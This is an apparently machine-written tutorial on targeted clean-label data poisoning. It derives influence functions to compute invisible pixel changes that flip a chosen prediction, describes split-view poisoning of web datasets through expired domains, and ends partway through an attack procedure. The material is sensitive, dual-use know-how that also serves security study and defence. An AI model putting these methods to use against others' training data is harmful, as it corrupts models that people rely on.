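# Poisoning a training set with invisible image changes: influence functions and the flipping of a chosen prediction

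## What the attacker controls, and how this differs from altering the test image

In data poisoning, an attacker plants altered examples in a dataset that someone else will use to train a machine learning model. The attacker doesn't modify the trained model directly. In one narrow form of the attack, the attacker changes a few training images too slightly for a person to see, and the trained model then misclassifies one particular image, which the attacker chose beforehand and never alters. In 2017, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang did this to a neural network that told dogs from fish. They used influence functions, a statistical tool that estimates how changing one training example affects a model's predictions.

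Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, illustrate the danger with a luggage scanner. A security system sorts pictures of bags with a classifier, a program that assigns each picture to a category. An attacker wants the system to pass one suitcase as safe, but can alter only a small part of the training set. A person checks the whole training set, but the altered pictures look ordinary and keep their correct labels. The operators train the system, test it on other pictures, find nothing wrong and start using it. It works normally until that suitcase comes through, and then it passes the suitcase as safe. The picture of the suitcase is the target image, and each altered training picture is a poison image.

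The story simplifies one detail. The attack, as Geiping and colleagues define it, targets one image whose exact pixels are fixed in advance, whereas a real scanner makes a new image each time a bag passes through it.

### From a training image to a test prediction

A neural network turns the pixels of an image into a score for each category. The scores depend on the network's parameters, often many millions of numbers, which training sets automatically. The loss measures the network's error on a training image. It is near zero when the network gives the correct label a high probability, and it grows as that probability falls. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, showing how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that parameter increased slightly. A training program computes the gradient on a batch of images, moves every parameter a small step in the direction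 that lowers the loss, and repeats this thousands of times. After that the parameters stay fixed, and the network's output on a new image is a test prediction.

Since every training image contributes its own gradient, a change to any one of them shifts the final parameters slightly, and with them the predictions on all other images. The attacker's problem is to choose the change so that the shift does something useful. Geiping and colleagues write this as one optimisation problem inside another. Let $x_t$ be the target image, $y_{\text{adv}}$ the wrong label sought, $F(x,\theta)$ the network with parameters $\theta$, $\mathcal{L}$ the loss, and $\Delta_i$ the change to training image $i$ out of $N$:

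$$\min_{\Delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_t,\theta(\Delta)),\,y_{\text{adv}}\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta(\Delta)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\theta,\Delta_i)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on the changed training image $x_i+\Delta_i$ with its original label $y_i$. The right-hand part is the victim's ordinary training, which finds the parameters $\theta(\Delta)$ that minimize the sum of these losses. In the left-hand part, the attacker looks for changes whose resulting parameters give the target image a low loss under the wrong label. The target image $x_t$ has no $\Delta$ because the attacker does not alter it.

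Researchers have solved this problem directly for simple models. For a deep network, a direct solution would require differentiating through the entire training run, which Geiping and colleagues consider intractable. Attacks on deep networks therefore approximate the inner problem, and influence functions are one way to do so.

### The attacker's powers and aims

In security research, a threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker knows, can do and wants. The success rate of a poisoning attack is the share of attempts after which the retrained model gives the target image the wrong label the attacker wanted. Success rates mean little without a threat model.

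*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a survey by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), sorts attacks by whether the attacker can change the labels of training examples, their contents, or both. Invisible poisoning concerns the case where the attacker changes only the pixels and leaves the labels as they were. Attacks also differ in whether the attacker edits existing images or adds new ones. Geiping and colleagues let the attacker edit images already in the training set, whereas in the main experiment of *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018), the attacker adds one new image and leaves the rest of the set intact.

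Two numbers limit the tampering. The perturbation bound, written ε, is the most that any pixel may change, in grey levels out of 255. With ε = 8, a pixel value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. Geiping and colleagues consider bounds up to 16. Shafahi and colleagues also tested a bound of 2, which Koh and Liang had used. The poison budget is the number or share of training images that the attacker may alter. In the setting of Geiping and colleagues, it is usually below 1%. Their attack on ImageNet, a standard collection of well over a million labelled photographs, altered 0.1% of the images. The one-image attack of Shafahi and colleagues altered one of 1,801 training images.

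An attack with a small poisoning budget can still rely on a strong assumption about what the attacker controls. Shafahi and colleagues point to an earlier targeted attack, by Suciu and colleagues, in which poison images had to make up at least 12.5% of every training batch. An outsider who only contributes images cannot arrange that.

What the attacker knows matters at least as much as what they are allowed to change. Shafahi and colleagues assume an attacker who has not seen the training data but has the network and its parameters. This is plausible because many developers download a published network and retrain only its top layer on their own categories. They freeze the layers below as a feature extractor, which turns an image into a vector of features. The attacker can therefore have an exact copy of nearly the whole victim model.

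In the setting of Geiping and colleagues, the attacker knows only the architecture, or how the network's layers fit together. The victim trains every layer from scratch, starting from random weights, and shuffles the images and crops or flips them at random. The attacker cannot predict these random choices. They design the poison images on a proxy model, a stand-in network they can inspect fully, and the images must also work on the victim's network, which they have never seen.

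The defender has even less information. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), a recent paper on cleaning poisoned data, uses a threat model in which the defender sees the dataset but does not know the number of poison images, the target image, the wrong label the attacker wants, ε, or the method of attack.

Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy, which makes it easier to notice. Shafahi and colleagues cite a 2017 result in which tampering with 3% of the training set reduced a model's test accuracy by 11%, even with strong defences. A targeted attack changes the prediction on one chosen image and tries to leave other predictions unchanged. A backdoor attack teaches the model to misclassify any input that contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of the picture.

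### The mislabelled copy and the clean-label rule

An attacker with no restrictions would not need to alter any pixels. They could put a copy of the target image into the training set under the wrong label, $y_{\text{adv}}$. Deep networks can fit almost any training data, including examples with odd labels, so training will very likely teach the network this example along with the others. The training loss on this example is the same quantity the attacker wants to make small, so the victim's own training carries out the attacker's optimisation. Shafahi and colleagues describe this as a straightforward one-shot attack that works by overfitting, the tendency of a model to memorise individual examples.

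An attack that relies on wrong labels fails if someone checks the labels or if the attacker does not supply them. Human reviewers label many datasets according to what they see, and developers of malware detectors often take their labels from third-party antivirus programs. A human reviewer would catch a picture of a suitcase with a knife in it that was marked "safe". Shafahi and colleagues therefore proposed clean-label attacks, in which every poison image has the label that a human would give it. The attacker then needs no access to the labelling process, and could leave the images on a website for a program that gathers training data to collect.

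Under this rule the attacker has to get the effect of the mislabelled copy without adding the copy to the training set. They look for small changes to correctly labelled images that make the training steps from those images resemble the steps the copy would have caused. In Geiping and colleagues' example, the poison images are correctly labelled photographs of labradors, and the network trained on them classifies a particular picture of an otter as a dog, even though the training set contains no otter labelled as a dog.

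The clean-label rule and the perturbation bound are separate constraints, though papers often treat them together. A picture of a labrador overlaid with coarse noise still shows a labrador, so its label is clean, but a reviewer would wonder about the noise. The bound on ε is meant to prevent that. Geiping and colleagues require only that poison images pass cursory inspection, though professional inspectors also do poorly, missing over 86% of such poisons in a test that Han and colleagues cite.

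### Altering the test image instead

The better-known way to fool a classifier is to alter its input after training, leaving the training data unchanged. The altered input is called a test-time adversarial example, and many papers call the method an evasion attack. In the notation above, the attacker holds $\theta$ constant and looks for a small change $\delta$ to the test image that makes $\mathcal{L}(F(x_t+\delta,\theta),y_{\text{adv}})$ small. This calculation is much easier than the one for poisoning because there is no inner training problem to anticipate. *X-Adv* (2023) used this kind of attack against the X-ray screening of luggage, using physical objects to fool the classifier. The passenger in that case has to bring something extra to the checkpoint, whereas in the poisoning example the suitcase is unaltered.

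| | Test-time adversarial example | Targeted poisoning | Backdoor attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker alters | The test image | A few training images | Some training images, then each test image they want misclassified |
| When | After training | Before training | Before training and again at test time |
| Who must act at test time | Someone able to alter the input | Nobody | Someone able to add the trigger |
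| Damage to the model | None | Wrong on the target image, otherwise close to normal | Wrong on any input with the trigger |
| What accuracy monitoring shows | Normal accuracy | Normal accuracy, since one image hardly counts | Normal accuracy, since ordinary test images lack the trigger |

Poisoning is the only option of the three when the attacker cannot alter the test input. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of a retailer that wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer cannot edit the competitor's messages, but it can contribute to the filter's training data by sending its own emails to people inside an organisation. Face recognition at a staffed security desk is similar, since a guard would notice odd glasses or a patch on someone's cheek.

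This advantage comes with constraints. The attacker must choose the target image before the victim trains the model, and the attack has to work with whatever parameters training produces. Someone who alters a test image, by contrast, can try one version after another on a copy of the finished model. Geiping and colleagues describe backdoors as an intermediate case, in which the attacker has to alter both the training data and the test input but need not know in advance which inputs they will want misclassified.

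An experiment supports the last row of the table. Shafahi and colleagues repeated their one-image attack 1,099 times, with a different target image each time. Test accuracy, initially 99.5%, fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and 0.4 at worst. On a test set of 1,099 pictures, 0.2 points is about two pictures, so an operator watching overall accuracy would have no reason to suspect anything.

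### Reaching the training set

This attack is a practical threat only if an outsider can get poison images into a dataset that people use. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied whether an attacker could deliver poison, not what it does once delivered. They found that an attacker could do so for ten popular datasets at trivial cost.

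These datasets are vulnerable because they are distributed as lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, compiled by the non-profit organisation LAION, has some 400 million entries, each a web address with a caption. It leaves out the pictures for reasons of storage, privacy and copyright, so anyone who wants to train on them must download them. Months or years may pass between the compilers seeing a picture and a user downloading it, and in that time some owners let their domain names lapse. Whoever buys such a domain can serve any picture from the old address, and the dataset will still pair it with the original caption. Carlini and colleagues named this split-view poisoning.

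They found that 0.71% of the image links in LAION-400M pointed to expired domains. Buying enough of these domains to control at least 0.01% of the images, about 40,000, would have cost no more than 60 US dollars a year. To learn whether anyone still downloaded the images on these lists, they bought six domains for each dataset and logged the requests, returning only error messages. LAION-400M had at least ten downloads a month, and across all the datasets they counted over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

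They also tested whether this kind of access is enough to flip a chosen prediction. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 pictures, 0.00025% of the total, and left the captions unchanged. They then trained a model that matches images with text. The attack changed the model's classification of the chosen image in 60% of cases. This figure is rough because it comes from one trained model and ten categories, but it shows that controlling the pictures alone can be enough.

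An attacker in this position is not really bound by the clean-label rule. They cannot edit a caption, but they can place a copy of the target image under a caption that names the wrong object, and perhaps nobody will ever look at the pair. Carlini and colleagues observe that attacks on uncurated data do not need the stealth required in earlier work. Invisible changes are useful when a person, or a program that compares new images with old ones, checks the data before training.

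Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already done this and found none. In one smaller dataset, only one domain had both a new owner and changed pictures, and the owner was a speculator serving advertisements.

The datasets' maintainers have since partly fixed this weakness. Carlini and colleagues proposed that they publish a cryptographic hash of each original picture, a short fingerprint of the file that changes completely if even one pixel does. The download program then discards any picture that no longer matches its hash. Six of the datasets now come with hashes, including LAION-400M. When LAION (2024) announced a revised version of its five-billion-image list, it confirmed that it had computed hashes in early 2023 because of this research, and stated that checking pictures against them keeps unknown pictures out.

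That is true only for users who make the comparison. The usual download program, img2dataset, accounted for about three quarters of the requests that Carlini and colleagues logged. According to the documentation on its PyPI page, it can verify hashes but does not do so by default, and the option is meant for anyone who wants to be "extra safe". When Carlini and colleagues checked a dataset of 3.3 million pictures from 2018, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still had their original hash, because websites had resized or re-encoded the others. Insisting on exact matches therefore discards more than half of the available pictures, nearly all of them harmless, which gives users a practical reason to leave the check off. A fingerprint that ignores small changes would keep those pictures, but an invisible poison consists of small changes, and Carlini and colleagues expect that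 attackers could fool such a fingerprint. The lists remain in use. LAION still distributes a revised LAION-400M through the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where the download counter has shown 2,577 for a single month.

Hashes also don't protect against a picture that was already poisoned when the compilers first saw it, because the compilers would record the poisoned version's hash as genuine. General web crawls have no trusted original to compare with, and the newest evidence on this route concerns text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment posted on a random web page would end up in a language model's training data. About 3.4% of pages carry comments, 71.9% of inserted comments survive text extraction, and 5.5% of those survive filtering, which multiplies out to 0.13% of pages.

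Some deliberately planted text has already reached web archives and training sets. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of three tools that opponents of AI have deployed to waste web crawlers' time or feed them false text. It found 564 such documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and one in FineWeb, a published training set for language models. Artists can also use a tool called Nightshade to alter their own pictures so that they disrupt image generators. The paper reports 250,000 downloads within five days of the tool's release. Nightshade's users want a generator to go wrong on a whole subject, such as one named in a prompt, rather than on a single test image.

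## 1972 to 2017: from regression diagnostics to a gradient for training data

An attacker who can get pictures into a training set still has to decide which pixels to change. Even a small picture has hundreds of pixels, and testing a change to any one of them means retraining the model, so trial and error would be far too slow. The attacker needs a formula that predicts the result of retraining. Statisticians had developed most of that formula by 1982 to check their own analyses.

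### Which observations drive a fit

In *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, a 1972 Bell Laboratories memorandum, Jaeckel proposed a way to measure how uncertain a statistical estimate is. The ordinary jackknife recomputes the estimate with each observation left out in turn. If the results vary a lot, the estimate is uncertain. Leaving out an observation gives it a weight of zero. Jaeckel instead reduced its weight slightly and took the limit as the reduction approached zero, which replaces each recomputation with a derivative.

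Suppose that an estimate $\hat\theta$ solves the equation $\sum_i h(X_i,\theta)=0$ for some function $h$ of the $N$ observations $X_i$. Jaeckel found how fast $\hat\theta$ changes with the weight $w_k$ on observation $k$:

$$\frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial w_k}=-\,\frac{h(X_k,\hat\theta)}{\frac1N\sum_i h'(X_i,\hat\theta)}$$

Here $h'$ is the derivative of $h$ with respect to $\theta$. When $h$ is the slope of a loss, the numerator is the gradient for observation $k$ and the denominator is the average second derivative. This formula is already the influence function for a model with one parameter. Jaeckel noted that Hampel had defined the same kind of derivative in a 1968 dissertation and called it the "influence curve".

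Jaeckel averaged the squares of these derivatives to estimate a variance, but his last example shows what an individual derivative measures. For the slope of a regression line, the influence of an observation is proportional to its distance from the centre of the data multiplied by its residual, the gap between the observed value and the line. An observation at the end of the data can therefore tilt the line with only a modest residual, but one at the centre can't tilt it whatever its value.

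Five years later, Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, asked directly which observations matter most to a fit. His measure, now known as Cook's distance, is based on how far the coefficients move when the analyst deletes observation $i$. Computing this for every observation seems to require $N+1$ regressions, but one is enough. If $X$ is the matrix of inputs, $x_i$ the inputs of observation $i$ and $r_i$ its residual, then

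$$\hat\theta_{(-i)}-\hat\theta=-\,\frac{(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i\,r_i}{1-v_i},\qquad v_i=x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1}x_i$$

Statisticians call $v_i$ the leverage of the observation. It lies between 0 and 1, and is large when the inputs are unusual.

Cook tried the measure on a well-known dataset that relates American employment to six economic variables from 1947 to 1962. The largest standardised residual was for 1956, but 1951, the first full year of the Korean War, had the most effect on the coefficients. A search for the largest residual or the largest leverage would have missed it. Cook also made up four observations with the same overall effect, although the standardised residual of one was more than five times that of another. An influential observation need not look wrong, which helps an attacker who wants to plant one.

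*Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression* (Cook and Weisberg, 1980) extended the method to groups of observations and applied it to a cloud-seeding experiment in Florida. Cook and Weisberg warned that a fitted model may reflect the oddities of a few cases more than the overall relationship between the variables. Their book, *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982), is the usual reference for the general formula. They had in mind an analyst who wanted to find cases to examine and perhaps discard, and who had no reason to ask how to alter one.

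### The influence of giving one example more weight

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought this work to modern machine learning. Most earlier studies had used small datasets. The 1980 paper, for instance, had 24 observations and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang's derivation holds for any number of parameters.

Let $z_1,\dots,z_N$ be the training examples, each consisting of an input $x$ and a label $y$, and let $\ell(z,\theta)$ be the loss on example $z$. Training minimises the average loss

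$$R(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell(z_i,\theta)$$

and reaches its minimum at $\hat\theta$. At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so $\nabla R(\hat\theta)=0$. Now give one example $z$ a small extra weight $u$ and train again. The new parameters $\hat\theta(u)$ minimise $R(\theta)+u\,\ell(z,\theta)$, and therefore satisfy

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta(u))+u\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta(u))=0$$

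If $u$ is small, the new parameters lie close to the old ones. Write $d$ for the difference $\hat\theta(u)-\hat\theta$, and $H$ for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$ at $\hat\theta$. A first-order expansion around the old parameters gives

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta)+H\,d+u\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)+u\,\nabla^2\ell(z,\hat\theta)\,d\approx 0$$

The first term is zero. The last is a product of two small quantities, $u$ and $d$, and can be dropped. What remains is $H\,d\approx-u\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$. Solving for $d$, dividing by $u$ and letting $u$ shrink to zero gives the influence of the example on the parameters:

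$$\left.\frac{d\hat\theta(u)}{du}\right|_{u=0}=-H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

The gradient on the right describes how the loss on example $z$ changes with the parameters. At the minimum, the gradients of all the examples sum to zero. Giving one example extra weight makes the sum nonzero, and the parameters must move until it is zero again. How far they move depends on the Hessian, which measures the curvature of the average loss in each direction. A small move is enough where the loss curves steeply, but the same gradient moves the parameters much further where the loss is nearly flat.

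The chain rule then gives the effect on the loss of a test example $z_t$:

$$\left.\frac{d\,\ell(z_t,\hat\theta(u))}{du}\right|_{u=0}=-\,\nabla\ell(z_t,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

Koh and Liang tested whether both the training loss and the Hessian matter when calculating influence, using a simple classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. In this model the gradient is small when an example already fits well, so examples with high loss have the most influence. Leaving out the training loss exaggerated the importance of many images. Leaving out the Hessian made every training 7 seem to help the model recognise a test 7, although many made it harder.

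Each example has weight $1/N$ in the average, so removing one corresponds to $u=-1/N$. For linear regression, this value gives Cook's expression without the denominator $1-v_i$. The average of the leverages $v_i$ is the number of parameters divided by $N$, so in a large dataset with few parameters the denominator is typically close to 1 and the two results nearly agree.

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, so that $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero, and that the loss has second derivatives, so that the Hessian $H$ exists. The loss must also be strictly convex (bowl-shaped), so that retraining can reach only one minimum, and its curvature there must be nonzero in every direction, so that $H$ has an inverse. Deep networks generally break these assumptions, and researchers still disagree about how much that matters.

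### The influence of changing an input

Jaeckel pointed out that he was differentiating with respect to an observation's weight, not its value. An attacker who alters a training image changes its pixels but not its weight. The weight formula still gives the effect of this change, because replacing an example is the same as removing the old version and adding the new one.

Let $z'=(x+\Delta,\,y)$ be the altered version of $z=(x,y)$, with the label unchanged. Move a small weight $u$ from the old version to the new, so that training minimises $R(\theta)+u\,\ell(z',\theta)-u\,\ell(z,\theta)$. The same expansion as before gives

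$$\left.\frac{d\hat\theta(u)}{du}\right|_{u=0}=-H^{-1}\big(\nabla\ell(z',\hat\theta)-\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)\big)$$

At $u=1/N$ all the weight has moved from the old version to the replacement, so multiplying the right-hand side by $1/N$ estimates the total shift in the parameters. The derivation so far does not require $\Delta$ to be small or continuous, because the weight moves smoothly from one version to the other. The formula therefore also covers a changed word or label, although Koh and Liang did not test attacks of that kind.

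For a small change to the pixels, one more approximation makes the result much more useful. The difference between the two gradients is then roughly $\nabla_x\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z,\hat\theta)\,\Delta$, where $\nabla_x\nabla_\theta\,\ell$ is a matrix with one row for each parameter and one column for each pixel. Each entry gives the rate at which changing that pixel changes the example's pull on that parameter. Applying the chain rule again gives the slope of the test loss with respect to the training pixels:

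$$\nabla_{\Delta}\,\ell(z_t,\hat\theta)^\top\Big|_{\Delta=0}=-\frac1N\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z_t,\hat\theta)^\top\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_x\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

The result is a list of numbers, one per pixel. A positive number means that brightening the pixel should raise the loss on the test image after retraining, and a negative number means that darkening it should. The matrix converts a change in pixels into a change in the training image's loss gradient, $H^{-1}$ converts that into a change in the parameters, and the gradient of the test loss converts that into a change in the test loss. The factor $1/N$ means that a single image has less effect in a larger dataset. Other things being equal, altering one image in a set of a million moves the parameters a thousandth as far as it would in a set of a thousand.

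### A worked example with two training points

A model with one parameter can be checked by hand. It multiplies an input $x$ by $\theta$ and assigns class +1 if the result is positive and class −1 if it is negative. Its loss on an input with label $y$ is $\tfrac12(\theta x-y)^2$. The two training examples are an input of 1 with label +1 and an input of 0.95 with label −1. The attacker wants to flip the prediction at $x=1$ and may change only the second input.

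Setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum x_iy_i}{\sum x_i^2}=\frac{1-0.95}{1+0.9025}=0.0263$$

This is positive, so the model puts $x=1$ in class +1. The two examples have similar inputs and opposite labels, so their effects nearly cancel and $\hat\theta$ is just above zero.

The Hessian is the average of the squared inputs, $1.9025/2=0.9513$. The gradient of the loss on one example is $(\theta x-y)x$, and the derivative of that with respect to $x$ is $2\theta x-y$. For the second example this comes to $2(0.0263)(0.95)+1=1.0499$. With $N=2$, the influence formula predicts that the parameter changes at a rate of

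$$-\frac12\cdot\frac{1.0499}{0.9513}=-0.5519$$

for each unit of change in the second input. Moving that input from 0.95 to 1.01 is a change of 0.06, so the predicted shift is $-0.0331$ and the predicted parameter is $0.0263-0.0331=-0.0068$. Retraining gives $(1-1.01)/(1+1.0201)=-0.0050$. Both values are negative, so the prediction at $x=1$ flips to class −1. The attacker has touched neither the test input nor any label, and the training set still contains an input of exactly 1 with the label +1.

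The formula for the test loss works equally well here. At $x=1$ with true label +1, the gradient of the test loss is $\hat\theta-1=-0.9737$. Multiplying this by the predicted shift of $-0.0331$ gives a predicted rise in loss of 0.0322, compared with 0.0309 from retraining.

The gap between prediction and retraining depends on how far the second input moves:

| Second input | Predicted θ | θ after retraining |
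|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (original) | 0.0263 | 0.0263 |
| 0.97 | 0.0152 | 0.0155 |
| 0.99 | 0.0042 | 0.0051 |
| 1.01 | −0.0068 | −0.0050 |
| 1.05 | −0.0289 | −0.0238 |
| 1.50 | −0.2772 | −0.1538 |

The prediction is a straight line that touches the true curve at the starting point. It overshoots because it uses the Hessian of the original data. Moving the second input outwards increases the curvature of the average loss (when the input reaches 1.01, the Hessian has risen from 0.9513 to 1.0101), so the parameter moves less than the formula predicts. The error matters near the decision boundary, where the formula predicts a flip that retraining doesn't produce if the second input is between about 0.998 and 1. An attacker can reduce this error by taking a short step, retraining, and recomputing the gradient at the new solution.

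The influence formula is much less accurate for predicting a removal in this example. Without the second point, the fitted parameter is 1, but the formula with $u=-1/2$ gives 0.538. The second point has a leverage of 0.474, and dividing the predicted shift by $1-0.474$, as in Cook's expression, gives the correct shift. Every assumption of the derivation holds here, so the error comes entirely from treating the loss of half the training set as a small change.

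### 2012: a gradient attack on support vector machines

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, derived a gradient of this kind without mentioning influence functions. A support vector machine separates two classes by a boundary with the widest possible margin on either side, while penalizing training points that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary. Earlier studies of poisoning had covered only simple anomaly detection methods.

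The attacker adds one point to the training set to raise the model's overall error. The attack starts from a copy of a real example with its label flipped, then moves this copy step by step in the direction that most increases the loss on a separate validation set. Biggio and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and the training data. They concede that knowing the training data is generally unrealistic, and suggest that a real attacker could use a substitute dataset drawn from the same source.

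The attack finds the direction using the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the solution of a constrained optimisation problem. For a support vector machine, these conditions sort the training points into those on the edge of the margin, those that violate it, and those safely beyond it. When the added point moves by a tiny amount, no point changes group, and the solution must shift so that the points on the edge stay there. Differentiating that requirement gives linear equations for how fast the solution changes. The chain rule then gives the slope of the validation loss with respect to each pixel of the added point. A long step might push some point into another group and make the calculation invalid, so the attack takes many short steps and updates the model after each.

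They tested the attack on handwritten digits, training on 100 images at a time to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. In the runs they show, one added image raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Flipping the label alone did much less damage. One poison image among 100 genuine ones has about 1% of the total weight, so these figures are weak evidence about larger datasets. In repeated runs with more added images, the error grew steadily with the share of poison, though it varied widely between runs.

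The changes to the digits were plainly visible. The bottom of the 7 straightened until it resembled a 1, the lower part of the 9 became rounder, like that of an 8, and noise around the outside of the 4 formed the shape of a 0. Each image came to look more like the class named by its false label. Biggio and colleagues set no perturbation bound and were not trying to hide the changes. They considered the need to control the labels an important practical limitation, which clean-label attacks later removed.

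### 2015: poisoning as a two-level problem

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, set out a general framework that covers many models and goals. It has the same two-level form that Geiping and colleagues later used for deep networks. Let $D_0$ be the original training data and $D$ the poisoned version. The attacker solves

$$\min_{D}\ \; A(\hat\theta_D)+E(D,D_0)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \hat\theta_D=\arg\min_\theta\ R(D,\theta)$$

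In the upper-level problem, $A$ measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants, and $E$, the effort, is a penalty that grows with the size of the changes. The lower-level problem is ordinary training. The two are hard to solve together because every candidate $D$ has its own trained model. Two-level problems are also NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method solves all of them.

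Mei and Zhu avoid this difficulty when training is convex and the attacker changes continuous values. They replace the lower-level problem with the KKT conditions that its solution must satisfy. For a model without constraints, there is only one condition, that the gradient of the training loss is zero: $\nabla_\theta R(D,\hat\theta)=0$. When the attacker changes an input $x_i$, the parameters must change too so that the gradient stays at zero. Differentiating the condition with respect to $x_i$ gives

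$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{dx_i}+\frac1N\,\nabla_x\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z_i,\hat\theta)=0\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta}{dx_i}=-\frac1N\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_x\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z_i,\hat\theta)$$

This is exactly the influence of changing an input. Koh and Liang derive it by moving weight between two versions of an example, and Mei and Zhu by requiring that the gradient stay at zero. The results agree because both are the slope of the function that maps a training set to its fitted parameters. In the two-point example, if the second input is $a$, this function is $\hat\theta=(1-a)/(1+a^2)$. Its slope at $a=0.95$ is $-0.5519$, which matches the value from the influence formula.

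Koh and Liang also describe the attack by Biggio and colleagues as mathematically equivalent to theirs. The reasoning is equivalent, but the matrices look different. The penalty in a support vector machine has a sharp corner, where it has no second derivative, so Biggio and colleagues use a matrix built from the points on the edge of the margin in place of the Hessian that a model with a smooth loss would have.

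Mei and Zhu's attack alternates between changing the data by one gradient step and retraining the model. In one experiment, the attacker altered measurements of 1,600 wines so that a support vector machine would predict quality almost entirely from alcohol content. In another, the attacker altered word frequencies in 4,601 emails so that a spam filter would ignore the word "credit". Both attacks reached their goals with less effort than simpler methods. On the paper's scale of effort, the scores were 370 against 515 for the wines and 232 against 390 for the emails.

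A third experiment shows that the best attack depends on how effort is defined. Records show that the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year trended downward from 1900 to 2000. The attacker may change the recorded numbers and wants a flat regression line. If effort is the sum of the squared changes, the best attack tilts the whole record until the line is flat. If effort is the sum of the absolute changes, the best attack alters only the final year, by a large amount. The final year is the best target because, by Jaeckel's formula for the slope, an observation affects the slope more the further it is from the centre. An inspector would have a fair chance of noticing that extreme value, and Mei and Zhu suggest that analysts check such points first.

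In these experiments the attacker wanted particular model parameters, whereas Biggio and colleagues wanted a high overall error. The same mathematics can be used to target a single prediction. If $A$ is the loss on the target image under the wrong label, its gradient with respect to the training pixels is the influence formula with that loss in place of the test loss. Making the changes invisible is a separate requirement. An effort penalty discourages large changes, but unlike a perturbation bound, it doesn't cap the change to any one pixel.

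## 2017: Koh and Liang flip predictions with one altered training image

Koh and Liang capped the change to each pixel so tightly that rounding every pixel of the altered image to a whole grey level had to reproduce the original. Biggio and colleagues had needed visible changes to mislead a support vector machine. Koh and Liang believed they were the first to mislead an accurate neural network with invisible changes to its training images. In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) again used influence functions to edit training data.

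### Finding the slope without building the Hessian

The attacker needs the slope of the target image's loss with respect to the training pixels, and the formula for it contains the inverse of the Hessian. A model with $p$ parameters has a Hessian with $p^2$ entries, and building and inverting it takes on the order of $Np^2+p^3$ operations. For a network with 20 million parameters, the matrix would have 400 trillion entries.

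Koh and Liang never build it. All they need is one vector,

$$s=H^{-1}b,\qquad b=\nabla_\theta\ell(z_t,\hat\theta)$$

where $b$ is the gradient of the loss on the target image. This vector is the same for every training image, so they compute it once for each target and each trained model. The slope for the pixels of training image $i$ is then

$$g_i=-\frac1N\,\nabla_x\big(s^\top\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z_i,\hat\theta)\big)$$

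with $s$ held constant. The expression in brackets is a single number, and standard machine learning software can differentiate a single number with respect to all the pixels at once.

To find $s$, they solve $Hs=b$ using Hessian-vector products. The product of $H$ with a vector is the rate at which the gradient of the average loss changes as the parameters move along that vector. A program can compute it by taking the dot product of the gradient and the vector, then differentiating the resulting number with respect to the parameters. This takes about as long as computing a gradient, and the program never stores $H$.

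Koh and Liang describe two ways to compute $s$ from such products. The first, conjugate gradients, minimises $\tfrac12 s^\top Hs-b^\top s$, which is smallest exactly where $Hs=b$. Each step needs one product with $H$, and therefore one pass through the training set. In exact arithmetic the method finishes within $p$ steps, but far fewer usually give a good approximation.

Stochastic estimation avoids the full passes. It starts from $s_0=b$ and repeats

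$$s_j=b+(I-H)\,s_{j-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. If $H$ were the number 0.5 and $b$ were 1, the successive values would be 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching the correct answer of 2. To make the series converge, Koh and Liang scale the loss down until no curvature exceeds 1. At each step they replace $H$ with the Hessian of one randomly chosen training example, which makes the step very cheap. The result is noisy but right on average, so they average several runs. In a network that has not reached a minimum, the curvature may be negative in some directions, and they then add a small constant to it, called damping.

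The series converges slowly in directions where the loss is nearly flat, and the flattest directions matter most in this attack. Along a direction with a curvature of 0.001, the series needs about 4,600 steps to come within 1% of the answer.

Koh and Liang's published attack did not need these methods, because it trained only 2,048 weights and an ordinary computer can invert a matrix of that size in seconds. The methods become essential when the attacker wants to compute the influence on all the parameters of a deep network.

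### The attack step by step

The attacker chooses a target image and a training image to alter, then proceeds as follows:

1. Train the model on the current training set.
2. Solve for $s$, using the target image and the trained model.
3. Compute the slope $g$ of the target's loss with respect to every pixel value of the training image.
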